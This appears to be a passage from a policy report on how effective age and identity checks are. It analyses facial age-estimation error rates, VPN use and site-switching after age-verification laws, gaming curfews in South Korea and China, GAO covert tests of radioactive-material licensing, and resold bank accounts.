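An invented example shows what a service gains and loses by using a challenge age, which is a pass mark above the legal age. Suppose the legal age is 18 and the software's errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with a mean absolute error of two years. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5 years. The chance that a person of age a reaches a pass mark of T is then

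1 − Φ((T − a) / 2.5),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Pass mark | 17-year-olds admitted | 19-year-olds refused | 22-year-olds refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 34% | 34% | 5% |
| 21 | 5% | 79% | 34% |
| 23 | 1% | 95% | 66% |
| 25 | Under 0.1% | 99% | 88% |

Raising the pass mark from 18 to 21 stops most of the 17-year-olds who would otherwise get in, but it also turns away four in five 19-year-olds. With a pass mark of 25, almost no 17-year-olds get through, but nearly nine in ten 22-year-olds have to prove their age some other way.

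Real software can do much worse than this. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS* reports NIST's first results, from May 2024, for a pass mark of age 25. On photographs from immigration offices, the best of six algorithms had a false acceptance rate of 4.7 percent, and the worst had a rate of 35.3 percent.

The worst result came from an algorithm whose average error on such photographs was 3.7 years for people aged 18 to 24. If its errors had followed a bell curve centred on the true age, about 4 percent of 17-year-olds would have passed, and even fewer younger children. The actual rate was higher, most likely because the algorithm tended to overestimate young people's ages, or made very large overestimates more often than a bell curve would predict. For this reason, Hanaoka and colleagues warn against judging a pass-or-fail check by its average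 error. A service choosing software needs to know how many underage users would pass at the threshold it plans to use.

Newer software probably does better. In Yoti's own tests, its software estimated that 99.3 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds were under 21, so fewer than one in 100 would pass a check that required an estimated age of at least 21. The pass rate for 17-year-olds alone is probably higher. The Australian trial reports a true positive rate of at least 92 percent for most systems at the 18 threshold when the estimated age was 19 or more. That term normally means the share of eligible people who pass, so readers can infer little from it about how many children passed.

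The Age Check Certification Scheme argues that people who expect age estimation to enforce an exact age misunderstand the technology. But raising the estimated age needed to pass sends more people to a document check, so the weaknesses of that check matter more. If most 19-year-olds have to show a document, most 17-year-olds will too, and some of them can borrow one from an older brother or sister.

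### Repeated attempts

A high pass mark does less good if a child can keep trying. Good practice is to allow no more than five attempts at an age check, but eSafety found that some platforms allowed ten or more.

If a check wrongly passes a 15-year-old 20 percent of the time and her attempts are independent, the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives her a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts and an 89 percent chance in ten. On these assumptions, even the recommended limit of five attempts lets in more than three times as many children as a limit of one.

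Because a person retries with the same face, retries may help much less, or not at all. Suppose that 20 percent of 15-year-olds look old enough to pass every time and the rest never pass. Then 20 percent get in whether they try once or five times. Now suppose instead that 10 percent always pass and each of the others has a one-in-nine chance per attempt. Then 20 percent still get in on the first attempt, but about 50 percent get in within five. A supplier's single-attempt error rate would be the same in both cases, so a platform would have to test repeated attempts by the same people to tell them apart.

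A child may also change something between attempts and learn from the result. Her chance of passing could then rise each time, making her more likely to pass within five attempts than the formula predicts. The formula therefore gives neither a reliable estimate nor a firm upper limit.

A limit on attempts also fails if the count resets. In another of eSafety's examples, a father reports his 15-year-old's account. The platform agrees that the user may be underage and asks for a new check, but lets the child choose the same face scan that gave the wrong answer before. eSafety advises requiring a stronger method at that point, such as a bank or ID check.

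At least one platform invited users who had said they were under 16 to take an age check, so that older teenagers who had entered the wrong age wouldn't lose their accounts. But most people who say they are under 16 are telling the truth. Suppose 1,000 such users accept the invitation, 950 of them really are under 16, and a face scan passes 20 percent of those 950 and 80 percent of the other 50. The platform would let 40 older users and 190 children under 16 keep their accounts.

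eSafety described these practices in March 2026 as concerns that needed further evidence, not as proven breaches of the law. By then, some platforms had already introduced reasonable limits on repeated attempts after discussions with the regulator.

### Accounts verified by someone else

A 16-year-old boy in the focus groups had completed a face scan for his younger sister when Snapchat asked her to verify her age. Unlike a disguise, this method works even when the software makes no mistake. He was a real person and old enough, so neither liveness detection nor a more accurate age estimate would have stopped him. The check tests one person at one moment, and somebody else can use the account afterwards.

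Neither survey shows how common this is. BMG does not report it separately, and Bursztyn and colleagues did not list it among the methods in their question. It may be rarer than borrowing a document, or children may not have had a chance to mention it. The same weakness lets strangers sell verified accounts, including accounts for AI services.

A service could close the gap by repeating the check periodically or by comparing a new picture of the user with the original. Comparing pictures requires keeping the original, or data derived from it, which gives up one of the main privacy advantages of age estimation. Repeating the check avoids that but makes honest users prove their age repeatedly. Among UK children who had got past a check, 34 percent of those who had used a VPN said regular re-checks would make them less likely to do it again, compared with 25 percent of those who had not.

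## Where do users go when a check appears?

When US states began requiring age checks on pornography sites, the time adults spent on the most popular sites fell by only about 10 percent. Time spent on the sites that restricted access fell far more, but much of their audience came back through a VPN or moved to competitors that had ignored the law. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) bases the 10 percent estimate on browsing records for about 550,000 computers, phones and tablets.

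### Why a VPN does not hide these users

The records come from Comscore, a market research company that recruits people to install software that logs which sites they visit and for how long. Because the software runs on the user's device, it keeps logging when the user turns on a VPN. A website can locate visitors only by the address their traffic comes from, so it would record a Texan using a VPN server in California as a Californian. Comscore knows each participant's home area, so the researchers could count that visit as Texan.

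The records do not show which visits went through a VPN, so Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from time spent on sites that users should not have been able to reach from home.

The researchers used the laws' different start dates to estimate their effect. They tracked weekly viewing in each of 15 states from 16 weeks before the restrictions began to eight weeks after, and compared the change with that in states without restrictions over the same weeks. If viewing dropped everywhere in July, for example, they would not count that drop as an effect of the law.

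Pornhub, the largest site, blocked everyone in all of the 15 states except Louisiana, so most people in these states never had the chance to prove their age there. The second- and third-largest sites ignored the laws. The study therefore mostly shows what adults do when they lose access to a site. More adults may stay on a site if they can pass an age check.

### Where the time went

Before the restrictions, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most popular adult sites, including 2.39 minutes on sites that later restricted access and 2.29 on sites that never did. The average is low because two-thirds of the devices never visited an adult site.

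| What happened to the time | Minutes per week | Share of time on restricted sites | Share of time on the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site never restricted access (noncompliance) | 2.29 | – | 49% |
| Continued on restricted sites (circumvention) | 1.41 | 59% | 30% |
| Moved to noncompliant sites (substitution) | 0.49 | 21% | 10% |
| Stopped (cessation) | 0.49 | 21% | 10% |

Cessation is the fall in total time spent on the 25 sites, substitution is the rise in time spent on the noncompliant sites, and circumvention is the time still spent on the restricted sites. Circumvention and substitution together accounted for about four-fifths of the time people had spent on the restricted sites.

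The largest share of viewing time, almost half, was on sites that didn't comply, so the laws had no effect on it. If those sites had also restricted access and their users had behaved like everyone else, at least 21 percent of total viewing time might have stopped. The share could have reached about 41 percent if everyone who switched sites had given up instead. Some of them would surely have used a VPN or found a smaller site, so the true figure would probably fall in between.

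### What a single site can observe

A company that judged the laws by its own traffic would greatly overstate their effect. The restricted sites lost 0.98 of their 2.39 minutes, or 41 percent, while total time on the top 25 fell by 10 percent. The gap depends on what is measured:

| Measure | Fall |
|---|---|
| Pornhub's traffic from a blocked state, located by internet address | Close to 100% |
| Time that people in the affected states actually spent on Pornhub | 54% |
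| Time on all restricted sites in the top 25 | 41% |
| Time on the top 25 sites | 10% |
| Time on all adult sites (more than 200,000) | 8% |

The first row follows from how blocking works. A site that blocks every Texas address will record almost no Texan visitors, even if many Texans still watch through a VPN. The block could therefore look nearly perfect in the site's own records, although people in the affected states still spent almost half as much time on the site as before.

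### How much of it was VPN use?

The estimate for VPN use is the weakest part of the decomposition because it is calculated as a remainder. Some people may have opened Pornhub and seen only a notice that it was blocked. Comscore's areas also sometimes cross state lines, so the researchers may have assigned some devices to the wrong state. They doubt either problem matters much. The results barely changed when they used only areas mostly within one state.

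A bigger problem is that the remainder also includes time from adults who passed a check honestly. Brown and colleagues consider this unimportant because Pornhub, where passing was impossible in almost every state, accounted for most of the time on restricted sites. But its share before the restrictions was 59 percent (1.40 of 2.39 minutes), and afterward more of the remaining time was on the other restricted sites. Those sites kept 0.77 minutes, or 78 percent of their earlier time, while Pornhub kept 0.64 minutes, or 46 percent.

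Some of these sites may have kept more of their audience because adults could pass their checks. Others may not have introduced any restriction yet, since the researchers classified sites partly by testing them in May 2026, well over a year after their browsing data ended. If none of the time on these other sites involved a VPN, circumvention would account for about 14 of every 100 hours rather than 30. The overall fall of 10 percent is the same however this remainder is divided.

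### What the study leaves out

The laws aim to protect children, but the panel consists entirely of adults. Two indirect tests of how minors responded gave conflicting results. Adults aged 18 to 24, the group closest in age to minors, cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. But on desktop computers, viewing fell more in homes with children than in homes without them. Children using a family computer may have been more likely than adults to give up, or parents may have reacted differently from other adults. Viewing fell by 15 percent or less in every group examined.

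Comscore's software does not record private browsing, in which the browser keeps no history. Private browsing doesn't get anyone past a block, so it need not bias the comparison between states. The researchers also found no increase in the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine marketed as private, which suggests that people did not start hiding their browsing when the restrictions began. Still, people who always browse privately may be especially unwilling to show a document, and the study has no record of what they did.

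The results also measure viewing time, and about one device in nine produced roughly 95 percent of it. A restriction could turn away many occasional visitors, including curious children, and barely change the total. The 10 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people stopped.

Eight weeks is also a short time. Viewing across all adult sites fell by about 3 percent in the first month and 8 percent in the second (plausible range about 5 to 11 percent), so people were not drifting back by then, but some may have gone back later.

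Some of the time that users appear to have stopped spending on adult sites may have moved to social media, which Comscore does not classify as adult. Use of TikTok and Reddit seems to have risen after the restrictions, but use of X did not rise. These estimates are imprecise, and the increases together would account for less than half of the missing time.

### What search data add

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) examined the same laws using Google searches. It compared states that passed a law with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of states without one, to estimate what would have happened without the law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51 percent. Searches for a large site that did not comply were up 48.1 percent, and searches for VPN services were up 23.6 percent.

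The first two figures are percentages of different amounts, so they don't nearly cancel out. In the browsing data, time on the largest noncompliant site rose by about a third, or 0.32 minutes per device, while time on Pornhub fell by 0.76 minutes. Because the noncompliant site was smaller to begin with, its gain offset less than half of Pornhub's loss. Lang and colleagues conclude that overall consumption probably fell.

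The VPN figure measures interest rather than use. Someone may search for a VPN once and use it every day, or search and never install one. Brown and colleagues also point out that Google assigns searches to states by internet address. A Texan who searches for Pornhub through a VPN is therefore missing from the Texas figures, which would make the fall in searches look larger than it was. But Lang and colleagues found that searches for the sites they studied closely tracked estimated visits between 2020 and 2025, and their results held up under many choices of method.

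Brown and colleagues describe two further studies that found effects in the same direction. Spencer (2025) found that searches shifted from compliant to noncompliant sites. Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared traffic in five states with laws and ten without, and found both substitution and a fall in total visits to 24 popular sites. Only the Comscore data can be used to track people who stay on a restricted site by using a VPN.

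### Britain after July 2025

VPN use in the UK jumped when stronger checks became mandatory in July 2025. According to Ofcom figures cited by BMG Research, the number of people using VPN apps each day doubled to around 1.5 million, then fell to 900,000 by November. The starting figure must have been about 750,000, so November's total was still higher by roughly 150,000 people, or a fifth, and nobody knows how many of them were children.

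The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reported that Ofcom had found a sharp and immediate drop in visits to popular adult sites. Those sites are the most likely to have introduced checks, so their traffic alone is misleading in the same way as Pornhub's traffic in Texas.

Ofcom has since looked at about 21,000 adult sites, using estimates from the web traffic company Similarweb. Total daily visitors fell by about a third, much more than the 8 percent fall in the US. Part of the difference may be real, because all ten of the UK's most popular pornography sites introduced checks, while two of the three largest sites ignored the US laws.

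But the two figures measure different things. Ofcom's total counts a person once for every site they visit in a day. Someone who went from three sites a day to one would count as two fewer visitors, even if they spent just as long watching. The estimates also miss people who had already connected to a VPN before they started browsing. Actual viewing therefore probably fell by less than a third, but it probably did fall, since 47 percent of adults in a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, said they had cut down since the checks began.

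To see whether users moved to sites without checks, Ofcom followed 58 sites, 17 of which had never introduced them. Traffic fell sharply at the sites with checks and stayed broadly level at the other 17, although ten of those gained visitors and one grew from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. Because thousands of other sites have no check, many users could have switched without greatly affecting traffic at these 17.

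Adults who could pass a check have their own reasons to leave. The *Appendix* on age verification from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade body, reports that 76 percent of adult users who refuse checks do not want to share personal information in connection with adult content. About half say they can find the same content elsewhere without a check. One French site told the press that fewer than 5 percent of people who reached its check completed it. The industry has an interest in making checks look damaging, but Ofcom also attributes part of the lost traffic to reluctance to share personal data. Adults may therefore account for much of the movement between sites.

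### What children did

Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) used software to track the devices of 701 UK children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these children, 54 (8 percent) opened at least one pornography site. About half of the 54 reached only sites with checks. The rest, 4 percent of the whole sample, opened at least one site without a check and so most likely saw pornography. Ofcom had changed its methods since the first round, so the results cannot show whether these shares had fallen.

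Nearly nine in ten visits lasted under 30 seconds. Ofcom has cited this as evidence that checks are an effective deterrent, but short visits alone are weak evidence that a check worked, because visits were just as short at sites without one. At the two most widely visited sites without a check, 58 and 75 percent of visits lasted less than ten seconds, compared with 41 percent at Pornhub, which had one. The children may still have been moving quickly from site to site in search of one that would let them in.

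Five children who took part in both rounds provide better evidence, though the sample is very small. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 before it introduced checks to eight afterwards. Four of the five also visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub in the first round and visited no other pornography site. In the second round he tried 25 sites and spent 25 minutes on one that had no check. Pornhub's check may well have kept him out, but he seems to have watched about as much pornography as before.

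Another child accounted for more than half of the time children in the study spent on pornography sites, and used only sites without checks. Ofcom left this child out of its averages, which is reasonable for describing a typical visitor. But including the child raises the share of total time spent on sites without checks from about a quarter to more than half.

The study could also have missed some circumvention. Turning on a personal VPN on an iPhone switches off the tracking software, and more than a third of the children who visited pornography sites did so on an iPhone. The Comscore panel did not have this problem.

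Surveys suggest that avoiding checks is common well beyond pornography. In a survey by BMG Research, 53 percent of children aged 11 to 17 said they had chosen a website, app or game to avoid an age check or to face an easier one. Thirty-seven percent had picked a service because it had no check, and 34 percent had picked one because its check would be easy to get round, so about 18 percent had done both. Only picking a service with no check is pure substitution, because a child who picks one with a weak check still has to get past it.

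Many of these choices were probably harmless. Of the children who picked a service with no check, 52 percent were looking for online games or gaming communities and 32 percent for online shopping. Only 21 percent were looking for adult content, which is about 8 percent of all the children surveyed. More of the children who chose a service with a weak check were looking for adult content (30 percent), perhaps because services that offer it are more likely to have some kind of check.

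### How easy it is to find a site without a check

Users can switch sites easily, partly because many sites have no check. Lavermicocca and colleagues visited the same 154 popular adult sites as if from each of four countries that have rules on age checks for pornography.

| Country | Sites with a check | Sites with no check |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 69 | 85 |
| France | 38 | 116 |
| Germany | 7 | 147 |
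| Italy | 4 | 150 |

At least 65 of the sites checked British visitors but not Italian ones. These sites had already built or bought a check, so technical difficulty is unlikely to explain why they didn't use it in Italy. Stronger enforcement in the UK is a more likely reason.

The list combines popular sites from all four countries, so it understates how many of the sites British people use have checks. Ofcom found that 64 of the UK's top 100 pornography sites had a check in June 2026. Another ten blocked UK visitors, which left 26 open to anyone. About 90 percent of the high-traffic sites Ofcom examined had a check, compared with a quarter or fewer of the low-traffic ones.

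The number of top-100 sites with checks has fallen steadily since January 2026 because people have moved to sites without them, and those sites have risen in the ranking. A regulator that counted compliance only among last year's leading sites would miss this shift.

Researchers at Georgia Tech found software from age-check companies on more than 1,500 websites when browsing from Georgia or Texas, which require checks, and on more than 500 when browsing from New York, which does not. Some companies evidently apply one state's rule more widely than required. Compliance was still low among sites that describe themselves as mainly adult, although the researchers' software could have missed checks that appear only after a user logs in.

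Search engines make these sites easy to find. In Ofcom's tests in May 2026, a third of the first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked UK users. In the tracking study, 62 percent of the children who visited pornography sites had come directly from a search engine at least once. Google and Bing have agreed to explore solutions with Ofcom.

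### Does displacement make matters worse?

Opponents of age checks often argue that the checks push people towards more dangerous sites. The Free Speech Coalition claims that traffic "simply diverts" to overseas and noncompliant sites, citing four sites in North Carolina. Two complied with the law and lost traffic, while two ignored it and grew. Four selected sites cannot show how total traffic changed. In the browsing data from Brown and colleagues, about half of the browsing time that restricted sites lost moved to noncompliant sites, and the rest disappeared.

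We can use that split to calculate how harmful the new sites would have to be for total harm to rise. Suppose a minute on a restricted site does one unit of harm and a minute on the sites people moved to does h units. The 0.98 minutes that left the restricted sites used to do 0.98 units of harm, and the 0.49 minutes that moved elsewhere do 0.49h. Total harm rises only if h is greater than 2, meaning the new sites are more than twice as harmful per minute. If all 0.98 minutes had moved elsewhere, any h above 1 would be enough. The split is for adults and could be quite different for children.

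No study described here measured what people saw on the sites they moved to. The British and Irish Law Education Technology Association, a group of legal academics, told Ofcom that users can end up on noncompliant sites with pirated or illegal content. That is plausible, but the statement doesn't show how often it happens. In the US, nearly all of the substitution went to the two largest noncompliant sites, both free video sites much like Pornhub. The researchers found no meaningful shift to the many smaller sites outside the top 25.

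These big competitors could still have weaker rules about what users may upload. Pornhub removed all unverified videos after a newspaper column about child sexual abuse material on the site. Brown and colleagues cite a study by Madio and colleagues (2026) that found this purge also drove users to competing sites. Stricter sites can evidently lose users to laxer ones even when age checks aren't involved.

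A stronger argument against patchy enforcement is that it rewards sites for breaking the law. A site that introduces checks loses visitors and advertising revenue, and some of both go to competitors that don't comply. This gives the remaining sites a reason to delay adding checks. Ofcom reports that several of the companies it questioned lost revenue as their traffic fell, and suggests that smaller sites may be less able to absorb the loss.

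Pornhub's owner, Aylo, proposes moving the check to the user's device, which would confirm the user's age once and pass the result to every adult site. Brown and colleagues think this could reduce VPN use, since the device would send the same result wherever the user appeared to be. A device check would not stop anyone from moving to a site that ignored the result.

AVPA, the age-check industry's trade association, told Ofcom that the UK rollout was the largest coordinated national deployment of age checks ever. Wider coverage leaves people with fewer unchecked sites to switch to, but the industry also profits from every additional check.

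Ofcom accepts that checks are working at individual sites but not yet across the sector, which it blames on users moving to sites without them. It is responding mainly through enforcement, giving priority to sites that are gaining users because they have no check. By July 2026 it had opened 23 investigations covering 88 adult sites, and 73 percent of those sites had since introduced checks or blocked UK users. It had also fined seven companies about £4.4 million in total, and it takes into account how much a company has gained from breaking the rules.

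Eighty-eight sites is a tiny fraction of the roughly 20,000 that Ofcom estimates people in the UK visit. Whether 88 is enough depends on how concentrated the audience is. In the US data, the top 25 sites had about three-quarters of all viewing time, so action against a few large sites that lacked checks could have prevented most of the switching. The UK's top ten have only about a fifth of visitors to adult sites. Counting visitors gives small sites more weight than counting hours would, but with an audience this scattered, a regulator may still have to pursue many more sites to get the same result.

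## What do older identity and licence checks show?

Most children who get past an age check do it with a false birth date. A determined adult might forge a licence, or rent an office for a company that doesn't exist. US government investigators did both to test the controls on radioactive material, and got past them more than once. They failed when an official visited the premises and asked hard questions. Limits on children's gaming in South Korea and China rely on official identities, but a child can borrow a parent's. Even banks, which keep monitoring their customers, struggle with accounts that one person opens and another uses.

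### South Korea's night-time ban

From 20 November 2011 to the end of 2021, South Korea barred under-16s from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m., according to *Shutdown System Abolished from 2022* (Han, 2021). Game companies had to confirm each user's real name and age at sign-up, so in principle they knew which users to block. Providers who broke the ban faced up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 10 million won, according to *Status and Problems of Online Game Regulations for Juvenile Protection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2015).

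The ban had little measurable effect. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used national surveys from 2011 to 2015 to compare about 142,000 adolescents aged 15 or under with about 102,000 who were too old for the ban. The ban cut the younger group's internet use by an estimated 3.6 minutes a day in 2012 and 3.2 minutes in 2013. By 2014, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers found no change in sleep or internet addiction.

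This average may hide a larger effect on the few children who played at night. Kim and colleagues cite a 2011 industry report in which about 10 percent of 9- to 14-year-olds played between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. If those children accounted for the whole reduction in 2012, each spent about 36 minutes less online a day. The surveys also measured all internet use, so they would not show a change if a child switched from games to videos at midnight. Neither point explains why the effect faded.

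Critics objected that children would use the identity of a parent or older sibling. Kim and colleagues, who defend the ban, reply that obtaining someone else's identity takes some effort and that knowing it is illegal would deter children. They also note that parents could lend a child their login to play at night. Asia Economy reported that many young people used adult IDs or overseas servers, but that claim is too vague to compare with the British and Australian surveys.

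Thailand had tried a similar limit in 2003, with a more demanding check for adults. Anyone who wanted to play after 10 p.m. had to take an ID card and a photo to a post office, which passed the details to game companies so that they could issue a new login. This check could not confirm who later used the login. Kim and colleagues report that the limit failed because the government only recommended it, companies found it hard to authenticate users, and teenagers easily used other people's identification.

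South Korea's bigger problem was that children moved to games the ban did not cover, which they could play without borrowing anyone's identity. The ban did not apply to mobile games, and Inquirer Technology's *How Minecraft became R-rated game in S. Korea* (2021) cites a 2020 survey in which 91 percent of Korean game users played on mobile devices. Bahk's *Korea to lift game curfew for children* reports that ministries gave this as a reason for the repeal and added that children now used the internet mainly for videos and social media.

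The ban also led to false refusals. Microsoft required Korean users of its online gaming service to be at least 19, rather than build a system that shut out under-16s only at night. When it later moved players of one edition of Minecraft onto that service, the game, which was rated suitable for seven-year-olds, became off limits to Korean children at any hour. Han reports that the backlash set off the debate that ended the ban.

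South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld the identity check itself in November 2025, according to *Minors’ Digital Rights Trapped in State Paternalism* (2026), a critical account by the digital rights group Open Net Korea. The majority reasoned partly that a single check at registration is not a substantial barrier to users. But a single check can't detect whether someone else later takes over the account.

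### China's playtime limits

China's limits are much stricter. From November 2019, game companies had to establish players' real identities, limit under-18s to 90 minutes a day (three hours on public holidays), and stop them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Since September 2021, minors have been allowed to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

The largest study, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), found no reduction in heavy play after the 2019 limit. It covered seven billion hours of play, from 11 weeks before the limit to 11 weeks after it, across 2.4 billion gamer profiles (one person can have several). The share of profiles playing more than four hours a day, six days a week, which the researchers defined as heavy play, rose from 0.77 to 0.88 percent. Average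 play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. Heavy play increased by more than this in several other countries, including Belgium and Sweden, so the researchers do not think the limit backfired. They also found no reduction after the 2021 change.

However, the study could have missed even a large effect on children, because the records did not include players' ages. Tencent, a large Chinese game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4 percent of playing time on its games in September 2020. If that share applied here and every child had stopped playing, total playing time would have fallen by 6.4 percent. Average playing time rose by about 7 percent, so ordinary changes in adults' habits could have hidden the effect of all children stopping. Tencent's figure dates from after the first limit, so the share of minors may have been higher before it.

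The records also came only from games made with Unity, a development tool that small companies often use. Zendle and colleagues suggest that these companies may have been less able than Tencent to check ages, and that some heavy players may have moved to their games. Children may also have borrowed adults' accounts, which would make those accounts look more heavily used. The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective, but they can't tell whether children evaded the limit or companies failed to apply it.

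Surveys of children suggest that the 2021 limit did reduce play. For *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 430 adolescents three months after the limit began. All had previously played at least two hours a day. When the limit stopped them from playing, 14 percent used a family member's identity and 3 percent rented someone else's account. The researchers counted 85 percent as complying.

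That figure may make the limit look more effective than it was. About a fifth of the sample neither felt restricted nor reported breaking the limit. This is surprising because the sample had averaged three and a half hours of play a day, and the law now allowed about three hours a week. Some of their games may not have applied the limit, or some children may have been unwilling to admit borrowing an identity in a survey that came through their teachers. Many also found substitutes. Twenty-three percent played other games that had no limit, and 59 percent watched short videos.

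In *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) widened the analysis to 2,715 pupils, including lighter players. They put compliance at 94 percent and found that average play fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day. That is still about five hours a week, well over the legal limit. Unless some of this was offline play, which the limit does not cover, many of the children counted as complying must have been playing for longer than the law allowed.

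Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, followed 459 rural adolescents for a year from September 2021 and also found a fall in play. Weekly smartphone game play fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours among those with signs of smartphone addiction and from 2.7 to 2.4 hours among the rest. The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes, such as the children getting older.

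Some Chinese companies check players again after sign-up, using facial recognition at login and during play. This should catch a child using a parent's account alone, but not one whose parent agrees to do the face scan. Yang and colleagues list relatives' face scans among the ways to get around the limit, and suggest that indulgent grandparents may hand over their phones. In the 2024 survey, 21 percent of rural children broke the limit, compared with 11 percent of urban children. Zhou and colleagues think weaker parental supervision in rural areas may be one reason.

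### Sham companies and radioactive material

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, has repeatedly tried to deceive the controls on radioactive material. Hospitals and industry use such material, but a criminal could put it in a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter it. Buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from one of the states it allows to issue them. In an interview about its work, GAO staff counted four investigations:

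| Year | What investigators tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Bringing unlicensed material into the US with a fraudulent licence | Succeeded |
| 2007 | Getting a licence for a sham company, then altering it to buy more | Got the licence and commitments to sell them a dangerous quantity |
| 2016 | Getting licences for three sham companies | Two refused, one granted |
| 2022 | Buying material with fraudulent licences | Bought it from two US sellers |

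The 2007 investigators deceived two organisations. They first persuaded the NRC to license a company that did not exist. PBS (2007) reported that nobody at the NRC asked for a face-to-face interview, and that one employee helped to fill out the application. The licence allowed the company to buy five devices, but the investigators then altered it and were able to order 45.

Each deception needs a different defence. A site visit can expose a sham company, but it won't reveal that the holder of a genuine licence has since altered it. To catch that, the seller has to ask the regulator what the licence allows.

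GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a test carried out after the NRC had told officials to visit applicants they did not know. Investigators rented vacant space for three sham companies and did not try to make it look like a working business. In two cases, officials scrutinised the company during the visit and refused the licence as a result. In the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances without examining key parts of the business, and granted the licence. Since all three premises were empty, the outcome probably depended on how closely the official looked.

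The NRC responded with more training. In 2019, it also issued guidance that requires officials to visit every unknown applicant in person and ask whether the applicant can keep the material secure.

The NRC has done less to ensure that licences are confirmed with whoever issued them. It divides radioactive material into five categories, the first three of which are considered dangerous. Sellers must verify a buyer's licence for categories 1 and 2, but not for category 3. For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators used sham companies and fraudulent licences to buy a category 3 quantity from two sellers. According to the NRC, GAO began setting up five companies, with websites, across four states in 2020.

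GAO urged the NRC to immediately require sellers to verify category 3 licences. NRC staff had recommended such a rule, but it failed in March 2024 when the commissioners split two to two. As of March 2026, the NRC had not changed its position. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the NRC's reply that current rules keep material safe "regardless of their category" and that it judges the risk of a dirty bomb mainly by prompt deaths and direct health effects from radiation. The reply defends the rules based on how much harm the material could do and does not address how easily someone could buy it with a false licence.

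The boundary between categories is also a weakness because several category 3 purchases could add up to a category 2 quantity, as GAO concluded in 2016 and 2022. A rule for large requests therefore works only if someone tracks the total. GAO has recommended adding category 3 to the national tracking system, but the NRC has not done so.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology covertly tested DNA suppliers, and most shipped orders that their screening should have stopped.

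### What covert tests can measure

A covert tester knows that the application is false, so every approval is a confirmed false acceptance. A survey can count false acceptances only if people admit to them, which someone trying to build a bomb is unlikely to do. The regulator's records don't reveal them either, because a successful impostor is listed as an ordinary licence holder. A covert test can also identify the step that failed. In 2016, for example, GAO could trace the one licence it obtained to a single official's visit.

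The main drawback is that covert tests are usually small. GAO's test succeeded in one of three attempts. Even if the three offices were typical, that result is consistent with a true rate of false acceptance anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). GAO described the controls as effective in the other two cases, but an impostor needs only one licence and may be able to try again.

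The results could also be biased in either direction. GAO's investigators left their premises empty in 2016, and a criminal might make more effort to look genuine. But the investigators did not risk prison, and fear of getting caught may stop some real criminals from applying. A covert test measures how often a check fails when someone misrepresents themselves, while surveys and usage data are better for showing how many people try.

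GAO's tests also can't measure false refusals, because all the applicants were fake. An office that refused every application would have got a perfect score. A fuller test would include genuine businesses, to measure how many the same officials turn away and how long the others wait.

### Bank accounts that change hands

In most countries, a bank must verify a new customer's identity, understand what the account is for and monitor transactions afterwards. A criminal who doesn't want an account in their own name can buy or rent one from somebody who has already passed the checks. (Police call people who move criminal money through their own accounts "money mules".) Neither a site visit nor a call to the issuer would solve this problem, and the bank may have made no mistake at the start, because the customer really was the person on the documents.

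Stricter checks at sign-up don't prevent this trade, and they may raise the value of accounts that have already passed. The rental of gaming accounts in China is a small-scale version of it. Few children rented accounts, which Zhou and colleagues suggest is because renting is illegal. Cost may explain it just as well, since children can usually use a parent's identity for free.

Repeating the identity check may not help if the original customer is willing to pass it again. Monitoring is more likely to catch a sold account, because the buyer usually uses it differently. If a student's account starts receiving large payments from strangers and sending them abroad, the bank has reason to ask questions even though the student's passport is genuine.

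Honest customers also change their habits, which leads to false alerts. Suppose a bank has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are secretly controlled by someone other than the account holder. If its software flags 80 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest, it produces 800 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about 7 percent of the flagged accounts have changed hands. Closing every flagged account would punish more than 12 honest customers for each account correctly closed. The bank needs a second step, such as asking where the money came from and confirming the answer with an employer or another bank.

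Verifying identity is useful even after an account changes hands, because investigators can still trace the account to a real person. Someone who sells a bank account risks prosecution and may have trouble opening another, whereas a parent who lends a child a gaming login risks very little. Banks can also face penalties for poor monitoring. TD Bank, for example, pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in October 2024 after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years.

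It is hard to tell how much penalties contribute, because these schemes differ in many other ways. South Korea threatened game providers with prison, but its ban had little lasting effect, partly because so much gaming fell outside the ban. The evidence for careful site visits is stronger, although it comes from only three applications. In each, GAO showed officials much the same empty office, and the two who looked closely refused the licence.

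## How do AI services decide who is asking?

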